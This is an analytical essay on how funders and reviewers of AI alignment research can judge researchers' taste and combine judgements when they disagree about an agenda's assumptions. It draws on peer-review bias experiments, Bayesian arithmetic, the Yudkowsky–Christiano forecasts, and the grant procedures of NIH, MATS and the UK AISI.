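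The norm is also easier to follow for a discipline than for an alignment agenda. An economist can learn what good anthropology looks like from its departments, journals and textbooks, and a mixed panel may include an anthropologist. Few people work on agent foundations, and those best placed to say what counts as good work there may be the applicant's colleagues. The university panel can also fund good work in both economics and anthropology without deciding which is right, while a foundation that wants to reduce risk from AI still needs a view on whether the mathematician's premise is true.

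### Whether separate scores move separately

Many review forms ask for separate scores for the importance of a question and the quality of the method. These are useful to a foundation only if reviewers can judge the two independently. Mahoney measured how closely scores tracked each other among the reviewers who saw clear results, whether welcome or unwelcome. Their methodology scores correlated with their final recommendations at 0.94 (1 would be a perfect correlation), and with their scores for the data at 0.60. He suggested a "halo effect", in which a reviewer's general liking or disliking of the paper influences their judgment of every part.

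The correlation of 0.94 probably overstates the halo effect. Mahoney pooled two groups of reviewers who had been given different results, and that difference moved their methodology scores and recommendations in the same direction, which alone produces some correlation. Reviewers can also reasonably recommend rejecting a paper because its methods are bad. Even so, a reviewer's opinion of the methods strongly predicted her own recommendation and barely predicted another reviewer's opinion of the same methods, so the methodology score depended mostly on the reviewer.

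The halo effect didn't extend to relevance, since reviewers rated the topic highly relevant whatever the results were. But Mahoney's reviewers all cared about rewards and children's interest, so they had no reason to think the question was a waste of time. In a dispute about an alignment agenda, the reviewer usually does think so, and his data don't show whether a low opinion of the question would lower her score for the methods.

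In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 people to predict the outcome of a study before reading about it. When the outcome matched their prediction, people rated the methodology more highly and the findings as more important and more interesting. If a reviewer gives a paper high marks for method and importance, both marks may therefore reflect agreement with the result.

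There is a little evidence of this in AI models too, which some funders may be tempted to use as reviewers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which of two proposals was more important, more tractable and more novel, with a separate query for each. The models' answers on importance had correlations of 0.56 to 0.83 with their own overall preferences, but only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. This shows that a model's opinion about importance can be little more than its overall preference. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models had called more novel. The study doesn't show how the researchers themselves weighed importance, because the models supplied all the separate scores.

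### What nobody has tested

Mahoney's behaviourists and the TASTE raters were very different groups, but the members of each shared a general outlook. Even so, people in each group who judged the same work separately agreed hardly more than chance would predict. Mahoney thought training might improve this, but he warned that reviewers could reach perfect agreement by sharing the same biases. His warning also applies to the confident TASTE raters. Their 68% agreement shows that empirical researchers can converge on what they like. It may also show that some proposals really are better, but a theorist could fairly ask how to tell shared taste from real quality.

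Taken together, the studies also suggest that discussion helps. The TASTE raters improved, where they improved at all, after talking for an hour with someone who had read the same pages. Cooper's group ended closer together after many hours of discussion. In both cases, much of what the discussions uncovered was misreading or ambiguity, which talking is well suited to fixing. In Mahoney's and Koehler's experiments, the agreement effect arose when people scored alone, and neither researcher let reviewers with opposite beliefs talk to each other before giving a final score.

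None of this work covers the foundation's problem. The experiments varied a study's results and kept its assumptions the same. The foundation's reviewer doesn't dispute the mathematician's results, and may think his theorems are true, but she rejects the reason for proving them. This kind of disagreement probably also makes reviewers harsher about the work, but it might instead make them indifferent, so that they skim the proofs and give everything a 3. Testing whether conditional judgement works would require comparing reviewers who are told to grant the premises with reviewers who aren't, and none of the experiments did this.

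Someone could run a version of Mahoney's experiment on alignment research. For empirical work, researchers could write up one model organism study in two versions, one where the fix still works on a much larger model and one where it fails, and send them to reviewers who accept continuity and reviewers who don't. Results are harder to swap in theoretical work, because a proof either works or doesn't, but researchers could keep the theorem and change the introduction, presenting the same mathematics once as a step towards understanding advanced AI and once as a result in game theory. If reviewers who dislike agent foundations found more fault with the proof in the first version, the difference would have to come from the assumptions.

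Finding enough reviewers would be the main difficulty. Fifty-three specialists answered O'Brien and colleagues' survey. Splitting that many people between two versions and two camps would put about 13 in each group, roughly the number Mahoney had, which is enough to detect only a large effect.

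## Whether choosing the right assumptions is part of research taste

In the experiments on reviewers, a preference for work that fits their own views counts as a bias, but some of it could be sound reasoning. If the mathematician's premise is false, he drew the wrong conclusion from roughly the same evidence the reviewer has, and drawing conclusions from evidence is a large part of a researcher's job. Whether she should think less of him for it depends on what goes into taste between agendas, the skill of choosing a problem. Some people think a reviewer can ignore the contested assumptions when she judges this skill, and others think that getting them right is most of it. A middle view is that a researcher's assumptions are weak evidence about his judgement.

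### Skill at a problem someone has already chosen

On the first view, taste is skill at making progress on an already chosen problem, and a reviewer from any camp can recognise that skill. ARC's judges applied this standard when they gave Abram Demski a prize for his ideas about a problem ARC had set. Lakatos held a similar view, since he thought a scientist could rationally stay with a failing research programme.

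The best argument for judging research taste separately from the choice of assumptions is that a reviewer can learn far more about a researcher's judgement from small choices than from the choice of agenda. A researcher chooses an agenda perhaps two or three times in a career, and in alignment nobody yet knows which of those choices were right. Over the same years, the researcher chooses hundreds of experiments or lemmas, and often learns within weeks whether each one was worth the effort.

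A false premise can also lead to a discovery. The astronomer Johannes Kepler believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fixed the distances between the planets. He wanted Tycho Brahe's observations partly to check this idea. The idea was wrong, but he used the observations to work out that planets move in ellipses. A reviewer in 1600 who dismissed Kepler because of his theory would have underestimated him as a researcher. But people tend to remember the false premises that led to discoveries, so Kepler's case doesn't show how often this happens.

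The first view is weakest in its claim that reviewers can recognise such skill across camps. Baig and colleagues found that empirical researchers barely agreed about empirical proposals. How reviewers judge the small choices also depends on their assumptions. If the mathematician sets aside agents that learn so that he can finish a proof, a theorist may see a sensible simplification, while someone who thinks learning is the whole problem sees bad taste.

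### Choosing the problem as most of the skill

Eliezer Yudkowsky holds nearly the opposite view. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he writes that the AI safety field has no "recognition function" that would identify real progress if anyone made it. He thinks almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. Wentworth has also accused researchers of avoiding the hard problems. Yudkowsky thinks a core alignment researcher is someone who can notice the lethal difficulties without anyone else pointing them out.

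Yudkowsky gives little weight to achievements in other fields. Someone who excels in a field where it quickly becomes clear whether results are right may do less well in one without that feedback. They also chose a field that would make their talent visible, which may not have been the field that most needed it. He concedes that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, are more likely to contribute than a random person.

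There is a good argument, independent of Yudkowsky's opinion of his colleagues, that choosing the right assumptions is part of research taste. In a mature science, researchers inherit most of their problems from the field, so a newcomer can do well without much skill at choosing them. Alignment has no agreed list of problems, so choosing is a larger share of the work, and someone who executes the wrong project perfectly may contribute nothing.

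Yudkowsky also argues that choosing the right assumptions isn't just luck. Young scientists have often started on a hard problem with great optimism and only later found out how hard it was. His example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which helped to found AI as a field. Its organisers thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. He says someone who knows this pattern should be as pessimistic as a veteran from the start, without having to fail first. On this argument, a researcher who assumes that alignment is easy has ignored evidence available to everyone.

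The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop badly underestimated how hard AI would be. But they included Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory, and John McCarthy, who went on to invent the programming language Lisp. A funder who had rejected them for that mistaken assumption would have turned away some of the best researchers of their generation.

A researcher may also neglect a problem because he expects it never to arise. In his list, Yudkowsky assumes that the first project to build very powerful AI will need to use it for a "pivotal act", a single drastic step that stops everyone else from building a dangerous system. One reader replied that many researchers don't discuss pivotal acts because they expect gradual progress, with early warnings and no project far ahead. Their silence doesn't show that they haven't thought about the matter. The same reader conceded, though,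 that many people he talks to haven't thought about how to ensure overall success.

Yudkowsky says some of his own analysis is certain to be mistaken, and that finding those mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. So a person could pass his test while disputing several of his points. Reading the list and agreeing with it isn't enough to pass, and neither is sharing his pessimism, as the mathematician does.

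It is hard to see how a foundation could apply this test. Yudkowsky writes that funders can't tell good work from bad unless he stands over their shoulders, so a reviewer would probably fall back on her own opinion of the assumptions. Anyone who has already read the list also can't show that they would have written it unprompted. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an abridged version last updated in May 2025, keeps the passage about the recognition function and leaves out those about geniuses and about writing the list unprompted, though that may only be for length. In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky is a little more hopeful about separating large payments promised for good work after the fact from payments made in advance to people who might do good work later. Paying afterwards would spare a foundation from judging people beforehand, but someone would still have to recognise the good work.

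The reviewer can still use part of the idea by checking whether the mathematician has found serious flaws in his own agenda before anyone else pointed them out. She doesn't need to share his assumptions to do this.

### Separate skills that are evidence about each other

On the third view, making progress on a problem and choosing true assumptions are different skills, but people with one are somewhat more likely to have the other. Quintin Pope's proposal to judge alignment forecasters by their record on machine learning in general depends on this kind of link. A reviewer can then use Bayes' rule, which gives how much new evidence should change a belief, to decide how much to infer from a disagreement.

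Let H be a contested assumption, such as "theorems about idealised agents will help people align real systems". The reviewer thinks H has a 20% chance of being true. Before she learns the mathematician's view of H, she thinks there is a 50% chance that he has good judgement. She supposes that people with good judgement are right about H 70% of the time, and people with poor judgement 50% of the time. Then she learns that he accepts H.

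A good judge would accept H in two situations, when it is true and he gets it right, or when it is false and he gets it wrong:

P(accepts H | good) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

A poor judge accepts H half the time whether it is true or not, so:

P(good | accepts H) = (0.5 × 0.38) / (0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.43

Her confidence in his judgement should fall from 50% to 43%. If she had given H a probability of 80%, the first figure would have been 0.62 and her confidence would have risen to 55%. The result depends heavily on how often good judges are right.

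| Good judges are right about H | Reviewer gives H 20% | Reviewer gives H 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 48% | 51% |
| 60% | 47% | 53% |
| 70% | 43% | 55% |
| 95% | 32% | 61% |

The first row is close to the first view, and the last row is close to the second, on which hardly anyone with good judgement gets the assumption wrong. So a large part of the dispute is about how often people with good judgement get the assumption right, and a reviewer has some evidence about that. If good judges are right 95% of the time, then about 95% of them are on the same side, whichever side that is. If strong researchers divide 60 to 40 over H, they can't be right more than about 60% of the time, and disagreeing with one of them should lower the reviewer's estimate of him by about three points.

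To check whether strong researchers disagree about an assumption H, a reviewer has to decide who counts as strong without looking at their views on H. If she rejects H and leaves out everyone who accepts it, she will find that strong researchers agree with her. Strong researchers do disagree on the three contested assumptions. For example, Leike and Hubinger work at the same company but forecast the difficulty of alignment differently.

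Some assumptions do justify a large shift in a reviewer's confidence. An applicant whose agenda required that language models can never deceive anyone would disagree with nearly everyone who has tested them. If the reviewer gives that assumption a 2% chance of being true and thinks good judges are right about it 95% of the time, her confidence that he is a good judge should fall from 50% to about 12%.

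In the original example, learning that the mathematician accepts H should also raise the reviewer's own estimate of H from 20% to about 27%, because he might be a good judge. If she were already sure that he was one, her estimate should rise to 37%. If good judges were right 95% of the time, it should rise to about 40% even if she were only 50% sure that he was one. So a reviewer who thinks any sensible person can see whether H is true should give more weight to people who disagree with her, unless she already has a low opinion of them.

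The shift can look too big if she counts a camp's beliefs separately. Three disagreements that each lower 50% to 43% alone would, counted separately, lower it to about 30% together. But researchers tend to pick up views on difficulty, continuity and theory together, so the three may amount to little more than one. The shift can also look too big if she forgets what else she knows. If a good judge is three times as likely as a poor one to choose the mathematician's lemmas, that choice alone takes her from 50% to 75%, and his belief in H brings her back only to about 70%.

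### Judging a source by whether it agrees

Two reviewers can start with the same opinion of the mathematician, do the arithmetic correctly and finish at 43% and 55%, only because they disagree about H. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) modelled similar reasoning among readers who don't know how good a newspaper is. These readers rationally infer that a newspaper is better when its reports match what they already expected. Newspapers want a reputation for quality, so they slant their reports towards their readers' expectations, which can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers.

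Grant applicants have the same incentive. If a foundation's staff are known to accept H, applicants who doubt it have a reason to say they accept it, which makes the statement weaker evidence of their judgment. If half of the applicants who reject H claim to believe it, the reviewer who gives H 80% would expect a good judge to profess it 81% of the time and a poor one 75%. Hearing an applicant profess H would then raise her confidence that the applicant is a good judge from 50% to only 52%. The foundation would also overestimate how many researchers share its views.

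In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news is less slanted when readers later get independent evidence of what happened. Readers find out the next day whether a weather forecast was right, but foreign news is harder for them to check. A funder who backs a researcher for agreeing that alignment is hard may likewise never get evidence of whether that view is right, or may get it too late.

A later model, from Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (2023), comes closer to a reviewer's position. In it, people judge how accurate their sources are by comparing them with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. The paper shows that a small bias can then produce large differences in trust when a person's own reasoning is only weakly related to the truth, as anyone's reasoning about superhuman AI probably is.

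Suppose the reviewer's opinions on alignment questions have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and 0.05 with her camp's line, and the camp's line has no relation to the truth. She knows that her reasoning is weak but not that it is biased toward her camp, so she expects a perfectly accurate researcher's opinions to correlate with hers at 0.1. The opinions of a researcher who only repeats the camp's line correlate with hers at 0.05. She concludes that he is half as accurate as a perfect source, although his opinions have no relation to the truth. Someone who always contradicts the camp's line would correlate with her at −0.05, and she would conclude that he is wrong more often than right. Gentzkow and colleagues also find that seeing a wide range of sources may not help, because people judge all of them by the same biased standard.

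Neither of these mathematical models measures how funders behave, but they do show that the agreement effect could persist among careful people who reason correctly from what they know. They also suggest a limit on the third view. The reviewer should make the small adjustment for H only once, and she shouldn't treat her resulting lower opinion of the mathematician as a further reason to doubt H.

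### Researchers who changed agenda

When good researchers switch to an agenda with different assumptions, their work should stay good if taste is mostly skill at a chosen problem, and change in quality if taste is mostly a matter of choosing true assumptions. Comparing their work before and after the switch would be a useful test, but there seems to be no systematic study of people who switched.

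Paul Christiano is the best-documented individual case. According to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast, he finished a PhD in learning theory, the mathematics of learning from data, in 2017. He then moved to experiments at OpenAI, where he worked on alignment and eventually ran the language model alignment team, and returned to theory at ARC. His work at OpenAI helped establish training on human feedback, which AI companies now use widely, and even a reader who rejects worst-case planning would rate his report on ELK highly. The quality of his work seems to have carried over between theory and experiments.

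Hubinger moved from conceptual to experimental work. He helped introduce the idea of mesa-optimisers in a 2019 paper, worked at MIRI, and now runs experiments at Anthropic that other researchers take seriously.

Both men changed their methods more than their assumptions, though. Hubinger thought alignment was hard when he was at MIRI and still does. Christiano expected gradual progress throughout. ARC used its worst-case assumptions as rules for a research problem, and Christiano didn't claim they were likely to hold. Their careers are some evidence that skill transfers between theory and experiment, but very little evidence about what happens when somebody gives up a core belief. Both are also famous successes, and a researcher who switched and then produced nothing would be much harder to find. People may also switch because their first agenda was going badly, in which case their work might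 have improved anyway.

A fellowship could run a better test by assigning each fellow two projects, one from each camp, and having reviewers from both camps score the results without knowing who did which. If the same fellows did well both times, that would support the first view. Since reviewers agree so little, the test would need many fellows or several reviewers for each project. It would also not measure the skill Yudkowsky cares about most, because the fellowship would choose the problems.

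### Forecasts made from an assumption

When an assumption about AI implies something that people can check within a few years, a reviewer can compare forecasters without relying on her own opinion of the assumption. Christiano and Yudkowsky have left the most useful record of such forecasts. Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, partly a response to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities, begins by agreeing that powerful AI has a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity. But Christiano expected AI progress to be gradual and fairly predictable, and Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps.

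In early 2022 Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano gave it 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had done it. If we take his forecast as 16%, he thought the result twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now put 67% of their trust in Yudkowsky on this kind of question. If no AI had managed it, that figure would have fallen only to 48%.

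Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* suggests caution even about that. He wrote that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much either way. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a different reason for caution. The models solved five of the six problems, and those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything a system had solved. But this shows only that the medal gave little new information to someone following AI in the summer of 2025. For judging a forecast from 2022, the relevant fact is that AI could solve such problems at all by 2025, which Christiano had thought unlikely.

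*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* compares Yudkowsky's and Christiano's 2022 essays with what had happened about four years later. Its writer, who isn't an alignment researcher, rates Christiano much higher. Christiano had expected developers to train AI on many short tasks and people to combine the results in large joint projects, which fairly describes how companies trained and used models in 2026. The writer complains that Yudkowsky's arguments rest on vague terms such as "sufficiently powerful", and that he was regularly the only one in these debates who made no testable predictions. But the writer agrees with most of Yudkowsky's 43 points. So a reader can share most of someone's assumptions and still come to think less of his judgement, which is the separation that the first and third views require.

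According to the writer, Yudkowsky usually answers that you can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. If his assumptions and Christiano's imply the same near-term events, those events can't be evidence for one set over the other. This is a fair defence against the charge that he was wrong, but it also means that his record gives a funder no reason to trust his judgement about which assumptions are right. The writer adds that other people predicted the path fairly well, perhaps because they understand something Yudkowsky doesn't.

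Readers disputed the marks. One thought the gap between the two men was small because Christiano had lost the bet, and reported that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in one year. He had earlier put the chance of a fast takeoff at around 30%, so if the report is right, his forecast has moved some way towards Yudkowsky's. Another reader said he had agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time, and would have predicted badly if he had relied on his understanding of MIRI's writing.

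The writer and readers didn't always agree on what had come true. Yudkowsky had written that the methods an AI finds for solving problems we want solved will readily generalise to problems we don't want solved. The writer called this wrong because companies spend billions of dollars training particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than others. One reader replied that software engineering, which speeds up AI development, is among the skills a cautious person would least want AI to have, and that nobody knows how to make a model much better at one job without improving it at others. Both thought somebody with experience at an AI company might be able to settle the question. The writer also removed a section after another reader said it misunderstood Yudkowsky's argument.

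On this evidence, the 95% in the Bayes example looks far too high for the contested assumptions. Two of the field's most influential thinkers each did better on one test, and both tests were about the pace and form of AI progress, where events can at least prove someone wrong. Good judges probably do worse on whether theory will help with systems that nobody has built, so the reviewer should use a figure nearer 60%. She should then lower her confidence in the mathematician's judgement by about three points because he accepts H. She would probably learn more by asking what he predicted about his own field five years ago, and whether he wrote it down.

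## Combining the judgements in a grant or hiring decision

Suppose the foundation can fund only one of two applicants. Researcher A is the mathematician, whose work matters mostly if H is true. H is still the claim that theorems about idealised agents will help people align real systems. Researcher B runs experiments on language models, and B's work matters mostly if H is false. The reviewer has scored how well each of them works, and she gives H a 20% chance. She can combine these judgements by working out an expected value for each applicant:

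expected value = P(H) × (value if H is true) + (1 − P(H)) × (value if H is false)

The two values depend on execution and taste, so she would lower A's value if she found a serious gap in his proofs. They also depend on the less disputed steps in each agenda, such as whether developers would use the results. She can use any units, as long as they are the same for both applicants.

| Applicant | Value if H is true | Value if H is false | Expected value at 20% |
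|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.5 |

A's work is worth something even if H is false, because some of the mathematics may be useful elsewhere and he may move to a better problem. On these numbers she should recommend A, although she thinks his main assumption is probably wrong.

She doesn't need an exact probability for H. The two applicants have equal expected value when 1 + 9P = 3 − 2.5P, so A is better if P is above about 17%. If she can only say that P is between 10% and 30%, she can't be sure who is better, but she can compare the possible mistakes. Choosing A loses 0.85 if P is 10%, and choosing B loses 1.45 if P is 30%.

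### Counting a disagreement twice

Now suppose the reviewer also cuts A's 10 to 5 because she thinks his approach is misguided. A's expected value falls to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8, and she recommends B. But she had already allowed for her disagreement when she gave H only 20%. The 10 is the value of A's work if H is true, so her doubts about H are no reason to lower it. The cut has the same effect on A's total as lowering her probability for H to about 9%, which she might not defend if asked directly.

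A much smaller cut would also have changed the result, since B overtakes A once A's 10 drops below 8.5, a reduction of 15%. The behaviourists in Mahoney's study scored identical methods 43% lower when the results went against their views. A methodology score isn't the same as a project's value, but an agreement effect even half that size would decide this case.

The researcher's belief in H doesn't justify the cut, even if the reviewer thinks that people who accept H probably have poor judgement. The 10 is his value if H is true, and in that case he was right about H. If his belief is any evidence about his judgement, it is a reason to raise the 10 slightly and lower the 1 slightly, which would hardly change the total.

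She has good reason to lower the 10 if a central lemma is wrong, or if he works slowly compared with other theorists. To check that she isn't lowering it because she doubts H, she can ask whether she would lower it as much if she thought H was 90% likely.

Other facts can be counted twice as well. One link in the half-page statement for the empirical agenda was the chance that developers would use the method and wouldn't have found it without this researcher. If the reviewer has already multiplied by that chance, she shouldn't lower B's 3 again because the field is crowded. Supporters of an agenda also double count. Someone who gives H a probability of 80% already gives A an expected value of 8.2. If he then forgives the gaps in A's proofs, he may pass over a more careful theorist who applied in the same round.

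A foundation can spot double counting more easily if it asks reviewers to give the probability and the conditional values separately, then does the arithmetic itself. It could also ask one reviewer who accepts H and one who doesn't to estimate the value if H is true. If they answer 10 and 5, each should list the faults they found. The sceptic may have caught an error that the sympathetic reader missed, as often happened in Mahoney's experiment, or may have no specific fault to list.

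### Grants, jobs and training places

The example assumed that the foundation was paying A to pursue his own agenda. H matters most in that case, because the money funds the agenda as well as the researcher. H matters somewhat less for a longer grant to someone who changes direction when the evidence changes, since part of the money then pays for whatever he works on next. The reviewer can account for this by raising the estimate of the researcher's value if H is false, provided the researcher has dropped a line of work before.

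When an employer chooses the problem, the candidate's assumptions matter little to the hiring decision. Suppose a company wants somebody to build lie detectors for language models, and the work is worth 4 if a first-rate researcher does it and 3 if a competent one does. The mathematician is first-rate but might drift back to his theorems and contribute nothing. B is competent and 95% likely to stick with the job, so B's expected value is 2.85. The mathematician is the better hire if he is more than about 71% likely to stick with it. This calculation doesn't involve H. The company's own assumptions affect whether the job is worth doing, but they affect both candidates about equally.

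The employer therefore needs evidence about execution and about willingness to work on somebody else's problem. A paid trial on the company's problem gives some evidence of both. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a similar post, a grantmaking fellowship at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Mentors help assign the projects, and the criteria are general skills, such as critical thinking, judgement and clear communication, plus some background in technical AI safety. Nothing in the description requires candidates to have an agenda of their own.

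A candidate's assumptions matter if the job includes deciding what a team works on, so hiring a research director is more like making a grant. They can matter in junior posts too, because someone who thinks a project is pointless may be bad at choosing its next experiment.

A training programme mostly selects people for what they could become, so a wide range of possible outcomes can be an advantage. Suppose a programme can give a year's place either to a steady applicant worth 3 or to an unproven one who has a 25% chance of being worth 10 and will otherwise achieve nothing. If the programme has to commit for the whole year, the steady applicant is the better choice, with an expected value of 3 against 2.5. But suppose it can review the unproven applicant after three months and, if they are doing badly, give the other nine months to someone steady. The unproven applicant's place is then worth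 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (0.75 × 3), or about 4.2.

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, works roughly this way. According to *Applying to MATS*, it looks for applicants who show strong reasoning and research potential, and a machine-learning background helps but isn't required. After 12 weeks, about 75% of fellows continue into an extension, based on their mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the milestones they produced. By then the programme expects them to work with high autonomy.

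The early decision is hard, which is a reason to keep the initial commitment short. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's selection data, found that application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. But mentors rated only the people who got in, so if the test helped to select them, it would look less useful than it is.

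A new researcher's assumptions are weak evidence of the work they will do in five years, and those assumptions may well change during training. A programme that rejects applicants who disagree with its assumptions will lose some who would have changed their minds and some who are right.

### How current procedures combine the scores

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, has a detailed public rule for combining importance with quality, called the *Simplified Peer Review Framework*. It applies to most NIH research project grant applications due on or after 25 January 2025. Reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility, each from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). They don't score the team, and only record whether its expertise and resources are sufficient, because NIH wanted to limit the influence of reputation.

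Each reviewer then gives an overall score. NIH (2025) tells reviewers not to average the importance and rigour scores. The overall score can't be better than the importance score, though the other factors can make it worse. For example, if a project scores 7 for importance and 1 for rigour, where lower is better, the average would be a respectable 4, but the overall score can't be better than 7. NIH's reason is that a strong approach can't make an unimportant project more important. This makes sense if execution determines what fraction of its potential a project achieves, since it can't achieve more than all of it.

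Reviewers use their judgement within the limit. NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, from January 2026, calls importance the "primary driver" of the overall score and asks second and third reviewers to give their reasons if they weighted the factors differently. According to NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, NIH then averages the reviewers' overall scores and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.3 becomes 13.

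NIH also has rules against one form of double counting. Its training slides (NIH, 2025) instruct reviewers to make a conditional judgement of the research plan, assuming that the expertise and resources are present, and to put any doubts about the team under a separate heading. The slides have no matching instruction to keep doubts about importance out of the score for rigour, although disagreement about an alignment agenda would do the most damage there.

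NIH's rule would be hard to apply to the mathematician. Reviewers judge importance by how far the project would advance its field "if successfully completed". He could prove every theorem and the project would still be useless if H is false. A reviewer who grants H might give his importance a 1, and one who rejects it might give an 8, and the limit would carry that difference into the final score. A foundation that copies the rule should first calculate importance as an expected value over H being true or false, and then let execution lower it.

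MATS combines its scores by formula. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, part of the same unsigned analysis, describes how it chose empirical researchers for summer 2026. AI models graded applicants against rubrics, and the composite score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The programme multiplied the research skills score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. An applicant with equal marks on all three parts of the composite would lose a fifth of their total for distant experience. Relevance here means how well a person's background fits a mentor's project, and the formula doesn't account for whether the mentor's assumptions are true. About 2,200 people applied, and roughly 600 went through to mentors based on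 their composite scores. The mentors whose agendas the fellows would join then made the final choice by ranking applicants for their own projects, and about 120 received offers.

Nearly 400 applicants also took an optional test of research taste, in which they evaluated an invented research direction. In random pairs of one applicant whom a mentor ranked and one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher taste score about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The composite did about as well for the same people. The two scores had a correlation of only 0.03, so the test seems to measure something that the composite misses. But the applicants who took it were stronger than average, and the benchmark was the mentors' own preferences, so we can't tell from this result whether a theorist would see taste in the same people.

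Scores for different qualities may not be independent, even when a form asks for them separately. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* lists four things that mentors rate during the fellowship: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. In the overall analysis, a single factor explained 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, though good researchers may also be good at several things. Either way, a funder who multiplied these ratings together would be counting much the same opinion four times.

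Other funders of alignment research list separate criteria without a formula for combining them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund, with a group of partners. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team is likely to deliver. An application has to pass all five criteria, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), which also says the fund doesn't prefer empirical studies to theoretical ones.

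Requiring a proposal to pass all five criteria stops a beautiful proof from compensating for irrelevance, but it rejects many good applications if reviewers are unreliable. If a reviewer wrongly fails a good proposal on each criterion 10% of the time, independently, the proposal passes all five only 59% of the time. The mathematician would struggle most with "actionable", which requires tangible outputs and a route to practical use. Experiments can pass this criterion more easily even if the fund is neutral between theory and experiments.

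The AISI staff who help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals don't sit on the final panel, to avoid "advocacy bias". Each partner may still score applications by its own criteria, and AISI describes its shortlisting as holistic, so the guidance doesn't fully determine how the judgements combine. UK AISI says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

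Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, lists fit with its research agenda, scientific quality and potential impact as separate considerations in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI, but it judges them "holistically", so nobody can check whether a reviewer counted the same disagreement under all three. Unlike the other procedures, Schmidt Sciences's call asks applicants to state what would happen if the project succeeds and what people would learn if it fails, and lists failing to do so as a common reason for rejection. The answers would help a reviewer fill in the two values in the formula, although a project can also fail when its assumptions are true.

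### Funding assumptions the funder doubts

A funder with many grants to make can spread them across different assumptions about H instead of relying only on its best guess. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, different teams should work from different assumptions. Some of the work will turn out to be useless, but at least one team is more likely to be right. On this view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps to cover the reasonable assumptions. Her example was MIRI, whose research she called somewhat controversial but quite useful, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

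The expected-value formula doesn't justify a portfolio by itself. If every pound did as much good as the one before it, the funder should give all the money to the kind of work with the highest expected value. A portfolio makes sense because the first few researchers on a neglected question usually achieve more than the next few on a crowded one. How much to spread the money depends on how fast the returns fall. Suppose the funder gives H a 20% probability, some work matters only if H is true, other work matters only if H is false, and both are equally valuable when they matter. The funder should then give all the money to the second kind if returns are constant, but some to the first if returns fall fast enough.

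| How value grows with money | Best share for work that needs H |
|---|---|
| Every pound does the same good | 0% |
| Four times the money gives twice the value | about 6% |
| Each doubling of the money adds the same amount | 20% |

Nobody has measured which row describes alignment research. For a £15 million fund like the Alignment Project, which makes grants of £50,000 to about £1 million, 6% is £900,000 and 20% is £3 million. The smaller sum might support one group of theorists for a couple of years, but it couldn't also support work on several other unlikely assumptions.

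The probabilities are also invented. None of the four procedures above has reviewers estimate how likely a proposal's assumptions are to be true, though Daniel Dewey did put numbers on MIRI's work when he assessed it for Open Philanthropy. In the example, lowering H from 20% to 15% puts B ahead by 2.6 to 2.4, and few people could explain why they believe 20% rather than 15%. The calculation is most useful for checking whether a decision depends on such a small difference. If it does, the foundation could split the money or look harder at the conditional values, for which it can get better evidence.

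The shares in the table apply more to the whole field than to any one funder. If the large funders give nothing to work that depends on H, a small foundation might reasonably spend its entire budget on that work, even if it doubts H as much as they do. The foundation would have to know what the others fund, because theory will get no money if every funder expects somebody else to pay for it.

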